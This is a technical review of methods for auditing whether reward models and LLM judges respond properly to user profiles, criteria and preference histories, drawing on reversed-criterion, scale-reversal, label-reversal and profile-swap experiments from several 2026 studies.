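*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) tested three reward models on responses to 127 questions. Of the questions, 77 came from opinion surveys and 50 were everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam. GPT-4o wrote one response to each question without seeing a psychological profile. Each reward model then scored each response seven times, once with no profile and once with each of six profiles placed before the question.

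The table gives Cohen's d, which is the change in average score from the no-profile condition, measured in standard deviations.

| Reward model | Distressed-Vulnerable profile | Driven-Assertive profile | Range over all six profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | +0.76 | +0.31 | +0.31 to +0.77 |
| DeBERTa-RM | −1.08 | −1.11 | −1.16 to −0.89 |
| Skywork-8B | −1.12 | −1.02 | −1.12 to −1.02 |

The effects exceed 1 in two of the models, and the profile condition explains 7–30% of the variance in scores. ArmoRM scores responses higher when given a profile, while the other two models score them lower. Harry and colleagues conclude that reward models treat vulnerable users in opposite ways, but Skywork lowers its scores by almost the same amount for all six profiles. It may be reacting to the presence of a long block of psychological text rather than to the user's distress. Testing a placebo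 profile, like the one Hong and colleagues used, would help to settle this.

The more basic limitation is that each question has only one response, so no calculation can separate the profile's overall effect on scores from its interaction with the response. Skywork's drop could be the same for every response, in which case it changes no ranking, or it could be larger for some responses than for others. The design can show that scores depend on the profile and that the direction of the effect differs between models, but not that any user would get a different response. Testing that would require a second response to each question, or 889 more scores per model.

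For the same reason, the study does not establish its warning about training. Harry and colleagues expect a language model trained with ArmoRM to prioritize vulnerable users and one trained with Skywork to deprioritize them. But the model only selects a response to the user it is given, and Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding the same bonus to every response to a prompt does not change the optimal policy. A bonus that applies equally to every response to a distressed user therefore has no effect on which response is optimal.

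### Should the score depend on the user?

Harry and colleagues argue that a good teacher adapts to each student, but that whoever grades the teaching should not mark it down because the student was struggling. On this principle, a response should get the same score under every profile, so b(p) and c(p, j) should both be zero.

The argument works well for b(p) but badly for c(p, j). Harry and colleagues also want chatbots to reassure anxious users and be direct with confident ones, but training on a reward model with no interaction would favour the same answer for both. They wrote their dilemmas so that the appropriate answer would depend on the user's psychology. They end by asking for reward models that respond consistently to psychological context, which is a weaker demand than asking for models that don't respond to it at all.

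Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe for Whom?* that evaluators need to know who the user is. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and money, and had OpenAI's o3 rate its safety from 1 to 7. o3 rated the advice about 5 ("safe") without a user profile, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it read the same advice alongside the profile of a highly vulnerable user. They did not formally check these ratings against human ones, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but ordinary financial advice could plausibly be riskier for someone deep in debt.

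The drop appeared for all three chatbots, so much of it may be a profile effect. That effect is useful here because the points on the scale have fixed meanings and a developer may want to know that a group of users is getting unsafe advice. However, it does not identify which of two answers is safer for them. A text-conditioned reward model that chooses between responses needs the interaction between profile and response. Whether it also needs a meaningful profile effect depends on how the developer uses the scores.

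### Where the profile effect matters

A score shift shared by every response makes no difference when a system compares responses to one prompt under one profile, as in pairwise verdicts and best-of-N sampling. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) bounds the quality lost when a system picks the highest-scoring of several candidates. The bound depends on errors that vary between responses, but not on an error shared by every response to the prompt.

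Score shifts matter when a developer applies a fixed threshold, such as keeping only essays that score above 3.5. Under Model 1, both of the nutrition student's essays pass and both of the business student's fail, although the model ranks the essays in the same order for both students. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports a similar problem with differences between judges rather than profiles. Twelve language models graded Brazilian practice-exam essays, and their average severity differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, even though their correlations with human grades were similar. Calibrating the judges on human-graded essays cut the worst-case share of false fails at a pass mark from 56% to 10%.

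In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) correct for thresholds by subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt. This also works for profiles. If the reward model scores the reference under the same profile, the profile effect cancels. With the economics essay as the reference, Model 1 gives the nutrition essay +2.0 for both students.

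Profile effects also distort comparisons across users. A developer who averages scores by user group could mistake a profile effect for a difference in how well the model serves each group. Correlating scores with ratings across all users partly measures how well the model predicts which users rate generously. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, showed that such a correlation can mislead when prompts differ in their average scores. Over 5,000 prompts with four responses each, a judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing responses by the judge's scores achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. For a personalized reward model, the tester should calculate these figures within each combination of user and prompt.

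The cancellation also fails if the two responses carry different descriptions. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added short identity statements to the responses themselves. For a Llama 2 7B reward model trained on legal-advice questions, putting "I am a woman" before both responses changed accuracy by 0.1 points. Putting it before only the worse response lowered accuracy by 18 points. A test script that mistakenly scores one response with the profile and the other without it could distort accuracy similarly.

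Finally, a scale with a maximum can turn a uniform shift into a tie. If a judge rates two responses 8 and 10 out of 10, and a profile would raise both by 3, both score 10 and the preference disappears. The decomposition counts this as interaction, although the profile contributed no information about which response the user would like. Testers should therefore check for ties and for scores at the top or bottom of the scale before treating an interaction as personalization.

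## Reversing or corrupting the description

Opposed descriptions like those in RPR take work to write. A quicker test is to alter the description the model already receives and check whether the verdict changes when it should and otherwise stays the same.

| Alteration | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed criterion | "Cites nutritional facts" becomes "does not cite nutritional facts" | The verdict flips |
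| Reversed history | "Chosen" and "rejected" trade places in a user's past choices | The verdict flips |
| Nonsense instruction | "Rate the responses at random" | Agreement with the original labels falls to chance, which is 50% for pairs |
| Deletion | No description | The no-description verdict |
| Paraphrase | The same criterion in other words | No change |
| Unrelated text | A version number, or criteria for another task | No change |
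| Renumbered scale | 1 becomes the best score and 5 the worst | The same verdict after mapping the scores back |

No single test is enough. A model that guesses passes the nonsense test, and Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) point out in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* that a judge ignoring its instructions passes the paraphrase test. An audit therefore needs at least one alteration that should flip the verdict and one that should leave it unchanged.

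### Which verdicts a flip rate counts

The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when the alteration should change them, and it depends on which verdicts the tester counts. For example, the invented Model A judged 500 prompts under two opposed descriptions. It was right under both on 310 prompts, under only one on 180 and under neither on 10. Its verdict changed on the 320 prompts where it was right under both or neither, which is 64%. It changed from one right answer to the other on 310, or 62%. If the model was right under the first description on half of the 180, it was right under that description on 400 prompts in total, and its flip rate among those is 310/400, or 77.5%. A model that guesses every verdict would average 50%, 25% and 50% on the same three measures.

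A judge that samples its answers can also change its verdict when the input stays the same. To measure this, the tester runs the unaltered input twice and records the share of verdicts that differ (the repeat-run disagreement). If 9% of verdicts change under a paraphrase and 6% change on a repeat run, the wording accounts for only 3 points. A scalar reward model doesn't sample, so its repeat-run disagreement should be close to zero.

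Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini the same 29 comparisons 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the judge's majority verdict. The paper calls this a flip rate, but it measures noise, not how often verdicts change when the description is reversed. The number to subtract from that second rate is how often two identical runs disagree, which is higher. If 14% of runs on a question give the minority verdict, two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24%. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality and shuffled the order of the responses, so the judges would probably be more consistent on easier pairs in a fixed order.

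Subtracting the noise can make a bad judge look good. A judge that guesses will disagree with itself half the time on a repeat and half the time under a paraphrase, so its excess disagreement under paraphrase is zero. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) ran into this problem in *JudgeSense* when they tested 25 judges on paraphrased instructions. They did not interpret results for tasks on which a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time. They had also withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because one "paraphrase" had reversed the meaning of yes and no, which made every judge look unstable.

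### Nonsense and negative criteria

In 2024, Pitis and colleagues added two extreme criteria to prompts from Preference Bench and Chatbot Arena. The nonsense criterion describes a game in which responses should make no sense and ratings should be random. The negative criterion is a request for bad examples and includes the instruction "You should give poor responses higher ratings". The table gives each model's agreement with the original labels. These models were not trained on RPR. Training on it moves most of these figures closer to their targets.

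| Model | Preference Bench: no criterion | Nonsense | Negative | Chatbot Arena: no criterion | Nonsense | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.4% | 49.3% | 30.9% | 72.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 91.6% | 28.9% | 30.8% | 77.8% | 45.2% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.0% | 67.8% | 80.1% | 60.6% | 28.9% | 58.9% |
| UltraRM 13B | 88.8% | 59.7% | 46.7% | 77.1% | 71.8% | 71.9% |
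| Mistral RM 7B | 89.4% | 80.8% | 50.5% | 77.6% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 95.0% | 87.6% | 71.1% | 70.6% | 68.5% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 88.3% | 73.8% | 86.5% | 72.7% | 54.3% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.1% | 80.0% | 77.6% | 64.2% | 62.4% | 57.5% |

Under the nonsense criterion, which was an instruction to rate at random, Mistral RM still agreed with 80.8% of the labels on Preference Bench. Its disagreement rose from 10.6% to 19.2%, so at most 29.8% of its verdicts, the sum of the two, can have changed, and at least 70% stayed the same. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell to 49.3%, almost exactly chance.

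The nonsense test is harder to interpret than these two cases suggest, because the criterion contains two conflicting instructions. A model that rates at random will score 50%, but one that looks for the more nonsensical response will score below 50%. Llama 3 Instruct 70B may have done the second, since it scored 28.9%. GPT-4 Turbo rated each response separately, and a judge that gives every response the same rating will also score 50%, because ties are broken at random. A scalar reward model such as Mistral RM cannot rate at random. At most, it could give scores unrelated to quality.

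The expected result is clearer for the negative criterion, because a model that followed it fully would reverse every verdict. Its agreement would then be 100% minus its agreement without a criterion, or 14.6% for GPT-4 Turbo on Preference Bench. GPT-4 Turbo's actual agreement was 30.9%, so at least 54.5% of its verdicts changed and at least 16.3% did not. Only GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 Instruct 70B fell below 50% agreement on both datasets.

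Mistral RM's agreement on Preference Bench barely changed under the nonsense criterion but fell by 38.9 points under the negative one, so the model does respond to added text. Llama 3 Instruct 8B showed the opposite pattern, losing 14.5 points under the nonsense criterion and only 1.8 under the negative one. Testing only one criterion would have led to the wrong conclusion about one of these models.

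### Reversed criteria on HealthBench

In September 2026, Bagaria and colleagues reversed individual criteria from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with pass-or-fail criteria that clinicians wrote. They took 1,000 conversations with responses from Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and had Mistral-7B rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite, leaving the responses unchanged. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, flipped its verdict in 16.8% of cases for Gemma's responses and 32.2% for Llama's. The researchers conclude that the judge is not very sensitive to the criterion.

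Most of the unchanged verdicts were "violated". For Gemma's responses, the judge answered "violated" under both versions of the criterion in 82.4% of cases and "satisfied" under both in 0.8%. If each new criterion were the exact opposite of the old one, every response would satisfy one of the two, and half of all correct verdicts would be "satisfied". The actual shares were 9% for Gemma and 19% for Llama.

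A second experiment makes it less likely that the judge is simply strict. Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion and reversed the response, using Mistral-7B to write one response to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. Across 493 pairs of responses, the same judge answered "satisfied" about half the time. A better explanation may be that many reversed criteria were not exact opposites of the originals. For example, if the original criterion is "names the correct starting dose" and the reversed one is "names an incorrect starting dose", a response that mentions no dose violates both, and the judge would be right to mark it that way. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that each reversed criterion reversed the meaning, but a criterion can do that and still allow a response that satisfies neither version.

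The response experiment also shows that this judge is weak. It got both verdicts right in only 37.7% of pairs and both wrong in 17.8%, for an overall accuracy of 60%. A judge that often cannot tell a response written to pass from one written to fail will respond poorly to a reversed criterion even if it takes the criterion into account. Mistral-7B, which wrote the reversals in both experiments, may also have caused some of the failures. The judge sampled its answers at temperature 1.0, which allows considerable randomness, and the experiments were not repeated to measure how much. The 16.8% and 32.2% figures are good evidence against relying on this pipeline, but they do not show that the judge neglects criteria in particular.

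### Exact opposites and the word "not"

A tester can exactly reverse a criterion by negating it. For example, a response either names the correct dose or does not, so a judge should give opposite answers to the two versions. *NegT2IBench* (2026) applies this to judges of generated images, which answer a question about each element of the image in both affirmative and negated form. Every answer should flip, but Qwen3-VL-32B flipped on 77.5% of elements and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 40.7%, so the smaller model usually gave the same answer to both forms.

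A judge that fails here may have misread the word "not" rather than ignored the criterion. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, isolated this kind of error by writing each of their rules for counselling conversations in different grammatical forms with the same meaning, so the verdict should never change. One rule asks the counsellor to summarize in the final turn. Its Korean negated form says that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarized, but then marked the rule as violated.

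On short constructed dialogues, the share of verdicts that changed between equivalent forms was:

| Judge | Korean rules | English rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 24.3% | 9.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5, which reasoned before answering, changed its verdict between the affirmative and negated forms in 3.5% of cases with Korean rules and never with English ones. Claude wrote all the rules and dialogues, which may have helped the Claude judges. Even so, negation in English seems to be a minor problem for strong judges in late 2026. A test of small judges should include a double negative like the one in the counselling rule, to measure how often the grammar alone causes errors.

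### Stricter, looser and reworded rules for 2026 judges

Weng and colleagues ran the closest thing to a reversal test on a frontier judge of 2026. The judges read a safety policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then answered "safe" or "unsafe". One test replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, which should change some verdicts from unsafe to safe and none from safe to unsafe. Another test changed the policy's wording or layout but kept its meaning, and three people had to agree that the two versions were equivalent.

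| Judge | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe | Changes from equivalent rewrites, beyond noise | Repeat-run disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 | 0 | 3.5 points | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 122 | 1 | 1.1 points | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol (frontier) | 59.0% | 118 | 0 | −0.8 points | 6.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 35.0% | 70 | 0 | 7.6 points | 1.1% |
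| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 32.0% | 64 | 0 | 3.6 points | 0.7% |

Of 516 changed verdicts, 515 went in the expected direction, so these judges clearly respond to the policy. The strict-to-lenient switch changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, while no type of equivalent rewrite changed more than 10.4% beyond noise. Weng and colleagues' results therefore don't support their conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength". The cosmetic effect is still worth fixing, since moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond noise.

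They also rate GPT-5.6-sol as "fragile" because 31% of the verdicts it changed under equivalent rewrites were on clear-cut cases. But the rewrites changed its verdicts no more often than repeat runs did, so those changes are probably noise.

The direction of the changes does not show that each one was right, because a lenient policy could make a judge more inclined to answer "safe" about everything, much as a profile can raise every score without changing the ranking. The benchmark has human labels under both a strict and a lenient standard, which would allow a direct check. Weng and colleagues built their main sample so that the two labels differ on half the items. If the 200 items in the switching test have the same mix, a perfect judge would change about 50% of its verdicts, so DeepSeek-V3.2 would be changing too many and Claude-Haiku-4.5 too few.

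Irrelevant additions to the policy can also change verdicts, as 2.5% to 10.5% did when Weng and colleagues attached version numbers and review notes. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a related problem when one prompt contains several criteria. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of medical criteria whether it saw each one alone or all of them together. Each response had up to ten criteria, and only 36% of responses kept the same verdict on all of them. Repeat runs gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time, so noise does not explain the changes.

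A strong judge can still follow a default instead of an explicit instruction. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a criterion that required the output to be in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English output because the user had written in English. One example does not show how often such errors happen, but a tester can look for them by writing criteria that contradict common norms.

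### Turning the scale upside down

Renumbering a scale changes what the numbers mean without changing what counts as good. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, did this for seven judges on five benchmarks, 35 combinations in all. A standard scale might define 5 as excellent and 1 as poor. They swapped the definitions, collected new scores and mapped each one back with

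s′ = (lowest score + highest score) − s

When a five-point scale is reversed, a score s maps back to 6 − s. A judge that gave a response 4 on the original scale should give it 2 on the reversed one, which maps back to 4. A judge that gives the response 4 regardless of how the scale is defined ends up with 2 after mapping.

Each judge also scored everything a second time on the standard scale. The deficit is the agreement between the two standard runs minus the agreement between the standard run and the mapped-back run. It was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations and above 2 points in 30. The table shows the results for six judges on SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries. The deficits come from unrounded figures.

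| Judge | Agreement on a repeat run | Agreement after reversing the scale | Deficit in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| gpt-5-mini | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 |

The reversal caused a deficit four times as large for Gemma-4-31B as for gpt-5.4. Their results in the middle column are equally good, but Gemma reproduces its own scores almost perfectly when nothing changes. Newer and larger models did not always do better. The Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters had a larger deficit than the one with 27 billion on four of the five benchmarks. For gpt-5.4, the deficit ranged from zero on JudgeBench, where the judge checks objective correctness, to 15.5 points on MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale.

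A judge can have a deficit and still prefer the same responses, because the measure counts any change of score, including a change from 4 to 3. If every score drops by one, the ranking stays the same. Gemma-4-31B had a deficit of 12.3 points on BiGGen-Bench and still ranked the competing systems in the same order. For gpt-4o-mini, which had a deficit of 24.2 points, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.286.

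As a remedy, Kim and colleagues propose scoring every response in both directions and averaging the results. Agreement with human ratings of individual responses rose in 13 of 14 cases, though by small amounts. This method doubles the number of scoring runs, and averaging any two runs removes some noise, so a fair comparison is with the average of two standard runs.

### Reversing the choices in a user's history

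When the description is a list of the user's past choices, the tester can reverse it by swapping the labels "chosen" and "rejected". Wang and colleagues ran this test in September 2026 in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, the study that provided the 85.95% figure for unchanged predictions. They fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama3.2-1B, as reward models. The input included four of the user's past choices, an approach known as in-context learning.

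The users were simulated. In the dataset UF-P-2, one type of user prefers the response rated higher for helpfulness, and the other prefers the one rated higher for honesty. UF-P-4 adds users who care about truthfulness or about how well a response follows instructions. PersonalLLM gives each user a different weighted mixture of ten reward models.

Swapping the labels in a history does not always reverse what the user would want next, so Wang and colleagues checked each altered history against the simulated users. They kept it only if at least one user fitted it and every user who fitted it would choose the other response to the new prompt. Of the predictions that had been right before the reversal, an average of 14.05% changed across the datasets and models, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

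Wang and colleagues think the models used the history, because including it roughly doubled training accuracy on UF-P-2, to 97.06% for Qwen and 99.81% for Llama. They infer that the models used the content of the past pairs but not which response the user had chosen.

The accuracy on new prompts gives a less flattering picture. In the table, the last column is for their own method, P-TTT.

| Dataset | Model | No history | History in the input | P-TTT |
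|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | Qwen 0.5B | 49.88% | 53.33% | 75.40% |
| UF-P-2 | Llama 1B | 49.92% | 51.88% | 74.48% |
| UF-P-4 | Qwen 0.5B | 58.35% | 60.46% | 64.00% |
| UF-P-4 | Llama 1B | 58.47% | 60.08% | 64.60% |
| PersonalLLM | Qwen 0.5B | 48.83% | 51.05% | 61.27% |
| PersonalLLM | Llama 1B | 49.97% | 56.02% | 62.50% |

Qwen went from 97% on its training data to 53% on new prompts, which suggests it mostly memorized answers. The history could have made memorization possible even if the model inferred no preferences from it. Suppose the training set for UF-P-2 contains the same prompt and responses for both types of user, with opposite labels. Without the history, the two inputs are identical, so no model can get both right, which would explain an accuracy of about 50%. With four past pairs attached, the inputs differ, so the model can memorize the answer to each.

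A model that is right 53% of the time on two-way choices gets most of its right answers by luck or from its default preference, and reversing the history should not change those answers. The low flip rate and the low accuracy are therefore largely the same finding, which is that these models did not learn to use the history. The flip test also rules out the possibility that the models reacted strongly to the labels but misinterpreted them. Such models could also score about 50%, but they would have changed their predictions far more often.

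Wang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty may be intrinsic to in-context learning. They added an instruction that explained the labels and told the model to rely on them. With this instruction, the Qwen model's flip rate rose from 6.83% to 8.98% on UF-P-2 and fell from 20.82% to 8.17% on UF-P-4. But the Qwen model has only half a billion parameters, which is very small for comparing four pairs of long responses and working out what the choices have in common.

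Larger models can use the labels showing which response a user chose, at least in a separate step. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a profile of a simulated user from a sample of that user's labelled choices, then gave the profile to their 7-billion-parameter reward model. Average accuracy rose from 52.8% with no profile to 63.7% with a profile based on two choices and 76.2% with one based on 32. The user's true profile gave 80.3%. For the user whose preferences differed most from the reward model's defaults, a profile based on 32 choices raised accuracy from 31.3% to 76.4%. GPT-4 Turbo could hardly have written such profiles without using the labels. A label-reversal test on a current frontier judge would show whether it can use them without writing a profile first.

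### Writing the choices into the model's weights

The method that Wang and colleagues propose is preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT). Instead of leaving the model to work out what the labels mean, it uses each label to adjust some of the model's weights for that user. It works in three steps:

1. The model reads each past pair. At the last token of each response it produces a list of internal activations, k⁺ for the chosen response and k⁻ for the rejected one.
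2. P-TTT updates a weight matrix W in selected layers: W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ. Here η sets the size of the update, and v is a vector based on the direction that the model's final layer associates with high reward.
3. The model scores new responses with the updated matrix. It no longer needs the history in its input.

The effect is to raise the score of a new response whose activations resemble those of responses the user chose, and to lower it for one that resembles the rejected responses. In the simplest case, with one adapted layer feeding straight into the final score, the history changes the margin between new responses A and B by

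D = η (v_r · v) Σ (k⁺ − k⁻) · (k_A − k_B)

where v_r is the weight vector of the final layer and the sum runs over the past pairs. Exchanging "chosen" and "rejected" in every pair turns each (k⁺ − k⁻) into its negative, so D becomes −D. This is the theorem that Wang and colleagues prove.

In the terms of the margin split, the margin goes from M0 + D to M0 − D, where M0 is the margin before any update. The theorem says nothing about M0, which stays the same. The verdict flips only if D is larger in size than M0, as these invented cases show:

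| M0 | D | Margin with true history | Margin with reversed history | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 | −0.5 | Flips |
| −0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 | Flips |
| +2.0 | +1.0 | +3.0 | +1.0 | Stays the same |

P-TTT's flip rate was 77.81%, against 14.05% for in-context learning. Large default margins may explain some of the 22% of cases that did not flip, but the experiment also departs from the theorem in two ways. The theorem requires every label to be reversed, whereas many of the test histories had only some labels reversed. If one pair out of four is reversed, only that pair's contribution to D changes sign. The proof also covers only a single block of the network, whereas the real models adapt one layer in every six, and the layers in between need not preserve an exact change of sign.

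Part of the high flip rate follows from P-TTT's design. The method enters each label into the update as a plus or minus sign, so reversing the labels pushes the scores the opposite way whether or not the model has captured what the user likes. Accuracy on new prompts is better evidence, and P-TTT improved it, but unevenly. It beat the model with no history by about 25 points on UF-P-2, which has only two types of user who want different things, and by about 6 points on UF-P-4. When Wang and colleagues kept the rest of the method but based the updates on predicting the next word, Qwen's accuracy on UF-P-2 fell from 75.40% to 50.12%, so the gain there depends on building the labels into the update.

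## Swapping in another user's profile

The swap test works with any profile. Reversing the labels requires a profile that records choices, but many profiles are paragraphs about a person's life or habits, which have no exact opposite. In the swap test, the tester takes a prompt and two responses that user A has judged, replaces A's profile with that of user B, called the donor, and still counts A's choice as correct. The tester then measures how much accuracy falls compared with using A's own profile.

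If accuracy stays the same when user B's profile replaces user A's, either the model ignores profiles or the two users have the same preferences. A drop in accuracy could mean that the model was using A's preferences, but B's profile usually covers different topics too, so a model that only matches topics would also lose accuracy.

| Donor compared with the user | Model that uses preferences | Model that matches topics |
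|---|---|---|
| Same topics, same preferences | No drop | No drop |
| Same topics, opposite preferences | Drop | No drop |
| Different topics, same preferences | No drop | Drop |
| Different topics, opposite preferences | Drop | Drop |

A random donor tends to differ from the user in both topics and preferences, so the swap lowers accuracy both for a model that relies on preferences and for one that relies on topics. To distinguish the two models, the tester needs a donor who shares the user's topics but not the user's preferences, or the reverse.

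The size of the drop also depends on how often the two users disagree. Let d be the share of pairs on which A and B would choose differently, and p the model's accuracy on those pairs with A's own profile. Suppose the model follows B's profile as accurately as A's. With B's profile it then picks B's choice on a share p of the disputed pairs, so it matches A on only 1 − p of them. Where the users agree, the swap should change nothing. Therefore

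drop = d × [p − (1 − p)] = d(2p − 1)

If the users disagree on a fifth of all pairs, a model that is right on 70% of the disputed pairs loses 40 points of accuracy on those pairs after the swap, but only 8 points overall. Even a perfect model would lose only 20 points overall, so it is better to report the disputed pairs separately. On those pairs the two profiles are opposed descriptions, and the drop equals b − w, where b is the share of pairs the model gets right under both profiles and w is the share it gets wrong under both.

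### Donors of increasing similarity

In their news-sorting study of November 2026, Romanova and colleagues replaced the single random swap with a series of swaps from donors increasingly similar to the user. Their system sorts an article into one of 15 categories, using six earlier articles from the user's history. The language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, stays frozen, while smaller trainable parts compress the history into eight vectors and pass them to the model. They trained the system three times and tested it on 1,605 articles from 323 users. Applying the results to reward models is an inference.

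They compared the user's own history with six alternatives:

1. **Random user.** Each user gets another user's history. The assignment is one-to-one, and nobody keeps their own.
2. **Similar user.** An embedding model turns each history into a vector, and an algorithm pairs users with donors so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. This raises the average similarity from 0.834 to 0.900.
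3. **Composite.** The algorithm takes the 400 articles from other users that lie closest to the user's average vector. It picks six, one at a time, each time choosing the article that brings the running average nearest to the user's own. The similarity reaches 0.948.
4. **Label-matched composite.** Each borrowed article must also have the same category as the one it replaces. A typical composite draws on about six donors and has a similarity of 0.941.
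5. **Masked history.** The trained system gets no history at test time.
6. **Trained without history.** A separate system goes through the same training with the history masked throughout.

| Condition | Accuracy | Points below own history |
|---|---|---|
| Own history | 79.4% | |
| Label-matched composite | 78.4% | 0.9 |
| Composite | 78.2% | 1.2 |
| Trained without history | 77.1% | 2.3 |
| Similar user | 75.8% | 3.6 |
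| Masked history | 74.5% | 4.8 |
| Random user | 69.2% | 10.1 |

The drop shrinks from 10.1 points to 0.9 as the donors become more similar to the user, and the remaining 0.9 may not be real. Resampling both users and training runs gives an interval of 0.1 to 1.8 points, but an interval based only on the three training runs is −0.3 to 2.1, which includes zero.

Much of the effect comes from the articles' categories. When Romanova and colleagues replaced the six articles with just their category names, accuracy was 76.7% with the user's own categories and 68.0% with a random user's. This 8.7-point gap is 86% of the gap with full articles. Showing the history instead of masking it raised accuracy by 9.7 points on articles whose category appeared in the history and lowered it by 0.7 points on the rest.

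The conditions rank in the same order without the trained components. When the histories were pasted into the prompt as plain text, with no training, accuracy was 66.2% with the user's own history, 63.9% with a similar user's, 60.7% with no history and 58.3% with a random user's. This untrained setup is the version most like a prompted judge.

On four other tasks, such as predicting star ratings, the random swap made no clear difference, so Romanova and colleagues did not build closer donors. An auditor can also save work by running the random swap first. If accuracy does not fall, and the users are known to disagree, closer donors are unnecessary because there is no drop to explain.

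### Why masking overstates the gain

Masking the history lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, but with the user's own history the system scored only 2.3 points higher than one trained without any. The figures differ because a system that always had a history in training has learned to rely on it. Without one it scores 74.5%, while a system trained on the article alone scores 77.1%. So more than half of the 4.8-point drop comes from removing an input the system depends on.

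The random swap exaggerates the benefit of the right history even more. With a random user's history, the system scores 7.9 points below the one trained without history. This gap makes up 78% of the 10.1-point drop and measures the harm done by the wrong history. Only 2.3 points of the drop measure the benefit of the right one.

For a reward model, masking the profile is the same as the no-description run at the start of an audit. A developer deciding whether profiles are worth collecting needs to compare the model instead with one trained on the same preference pairs without profiles.

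In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind with real people, but for models that write responses rather than reward models. They invited back 530 participants who had rated chatbot responses two years earlier. One version of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on everyone's ratings pooled together. Another also learned a separate set of numbers, called an embedding, for each participant. In blind conversations, participants preferred the version with individual embeddings to the original Llama model. It had only a marginal advantage over the pooled version, however, so the preference over the original model is not enough to show that personalization worked.

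Kirk and colleagues point out that pooled training may personalize a model a little, because people with different preferences ask different questions. A reward model trained without profiles could likewise pick up clues about the user from the prompt. A profile has to improve on that model's accuracy.

### Users the model has met before

In the news experiment, nearly all the test users had also supplied training examples, so recognizing a user helps predict the category. A rule that ignores the article and always predicts the user's most frequent category in the training data is right 67.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for always predicting the most common category overall.

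To see how much this mattered, Romanova and colleagues split the users in half, trained on one half and tested on both. The table shows, with 95% intervals, how many points accuracy fell when they replaced or masked the user's own history.

| Replacement | Users seen in training | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Random user | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| Similar user | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
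| Label-matched composite | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |
| Masked history | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |

For unseen users, swapping in a random user's history still lowers the score by 7.9 points, although masking the history lowers it by only 0.8. A tester who ran only the random swap would report strong personalization for people whose histories hardly help. A user's own history beats a similar user's by 0.65 points, with an interval that includes both zero and a benefit of 2 points. Because the interval is that wide and each of these systems trained on only half the users, a small real effect remains possible.

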